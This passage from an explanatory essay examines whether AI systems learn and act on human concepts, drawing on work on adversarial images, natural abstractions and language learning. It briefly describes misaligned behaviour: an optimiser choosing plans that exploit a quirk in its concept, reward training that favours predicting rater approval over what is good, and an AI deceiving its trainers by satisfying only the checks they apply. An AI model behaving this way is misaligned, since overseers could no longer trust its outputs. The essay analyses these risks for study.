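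Its main example is adversarial pictures, such as a photo of an apple that a network labels a toaster after a tiny change. Stanislav Fort and a colleague trained classifiers on the same picture at several resolutions at once and required consistent answers. The changes that could still fool these networks made sense to people. To turn a cloud into a mountain, for instance, an attack added a dark outline and used the white of the cloud as snow. So the human-like concepts depended on this design choice as well as on the training photographs.

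Differences between an AI's version of a concept and the human one may rarely matter in ordinary cases, yet determine what the AI chooses when it searches for the best option. Suppose it scores 10,000 plans by its own version of a human concept. Ten plans get the highest scores only because of a quirk in that version, and people would reject all ten. A plan chosen at random has a 0.1% chance of being one of them, so the two concepts appear to match almost perfectly. But an AI that always takes the top-scoring plan will choose one of the ten every time. An image search is less prone to this problem because it can only rank existing pictures, whereas an AI that acts can make new things that fit its concept better than anything ordinary does.

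A supporter of natural abstractions replied beneath the post that the important pressures are nearly universal, since every learner has to predict well with limited time and memory. If so, learners with many different designs should still converge on similar concepts. However, the same commenter guessed that "good" as people understand it is not a natural abstraction. The two accounts differ most over concepts like "good". They make the same prediction about apples in ordinary photographs, so tests on such photographs cannot decide between them.

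### Learning concepts from language

If an AI gets its human-like concepts mainly from human data, text is probably the richest source. Lupyan et al. (2026) argue in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* that every vocabulary contains thousands of abstractions that are much easier to learn than to reinvent. For example, few people could have invented number words, but children learn them readily. People without such words struggle with exact quantities even in a society that uses numbers.

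Language models learn by predicting text, and Lupyan et al. argue that a large enough model also learns the structure behind the text, which they call "the world through human eyes". For example, to predict what follows "The lantern was too dim to read by, so she", a model has to connect lanterns with light and reading. Sentences about desk lamps and chandeliers require the same connections, so grouping these objects together helps the model predict text, even though they look nothing alike.

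Much of the evidence concerns people, who learn categories more easily when the categories have names. People with language impairments after a stroke also have trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. Some evidence concerns networks, since image networks match human visual representations much more closely when they also receive language input.

Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues argue that language communicates thoughts without producing them. They found that the brain's language areas are not active when people do arithmetic or interpret actions. Lupyan et al. reply that language can help build a skill that later becomes separate from it in the adult brain. The most direct test for AI would compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. Lupyan et al. predict that the networks without language would do poorly on analogies and on working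 out what others think.

This argument gives a reason to expect human categories in language models even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is false. Lupyan et al. regard vocabularies as the work of many generations and deny that words simply reflect divisions in nature. A model can inherit that work only by learning from text, so the argument applies to ChatGPT but not AlphaZero. Text also includes what people write when they are mistaken, joking or lying. To predict what a believer in astrology writes, a model has to represent how the believer sorts people, but it doesn't have to sort people that way for any other purpose.

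### Concepts before values

Rane and colleagues argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can align their values. If someone pours equal amounts of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, a young child will think the tall glass contains more. An adult and a child may both want to share the juice fairly and still disagree, because the child does not yet have the adult's concept of volume.

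Rane and colleagues consider language vital but not sufficient for sharing concepts. When two people talk about apples, one may think of a red apple and the other of a green one, but both have held and eaten apples, so each can safely assume what the other means. Rane and colleagues propose connecting an AI's words to images, sounds and touch, and using studies of child development to set standards for what it should know about an apple. They also want AI systems to adjust their concepts during conversation, as people do. Companies already train models on people's rankings of their answers. This changes the models' behaviour, but nobody knows whether it makes their underlying concepts more human.

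Settling concepts before values works well for "pedestrian" and "volume", because people can largely agree on what these words mean without agreeing about what matters. It works less well for "fair", "healthy" or "harm". People who disagree about whether a tax is fair often disagree about what fairness covers, so settling the concept would settle part of their argument about values.

### Having a concept and acting on it

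An AI may have a human concept without its actions depending on it. Another comment on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* makes the same distinction about people, who have the concepts of complete selfishness and complete altruism but don't behave in either way. The experiments on stripes found something similar inside a network, where a layer could contain a direction for a concept even though that direction had no effect on the label.

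Training can lead an AI to act on the wrong concept even if it also has the right one. Suppose people rate 1,000 answers as good or bad and make 50 mistakes. A model that rates every answer correctly will match 950 of their ratings, while one that predicts what the raters will say can match all 1,000. Rewarding matches therefore favours the concept of what people approve of over the concept of what is good. One proposal is to let an AI learn about the world first and then train it on examples of human values, in the hope that it will use the concept of those values it has already learned. Wentworth put the chance of this working at 10–20%, even assuming that the AI had learned a simple representation of human values.

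Shared concepts can also make deception easier, because an AI that accurately represents what its trainers check can satisfy those checks and nothing else. Del Rivo worries instead that unfamiliar concepts could hide a system's reasoning from the people who inspect it. Making an AI's concepts more human would make its reasoning easier to inspect but would not by itself prevent deception.

Scientists have long had to work out what animals, infants and patients with brain injuries know when they cannot explain it themselves. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a summary of a January talk, suggests applying the same methods to AI. It adds that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that these patterns may reveal parts of what "concept" means that earlier research mostly overlooked. The models' errors on Vo and colleagues'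 chickens fit this description, since a child who correctly counted the legs on every ordinary chicken would be unlikely to miss a third one.

A test of whether an AI acts on a human concept therefore has to include cases where that concept and its likely substitutes lead to different choices. The assistant with the dog photographs might define "duplicate" exactly as its owner would and still delete the picture with the open eyes. Its owner could have found the problem by giving it copies of a few such pairs and checking what it deleted, but not by asking it for the definition.
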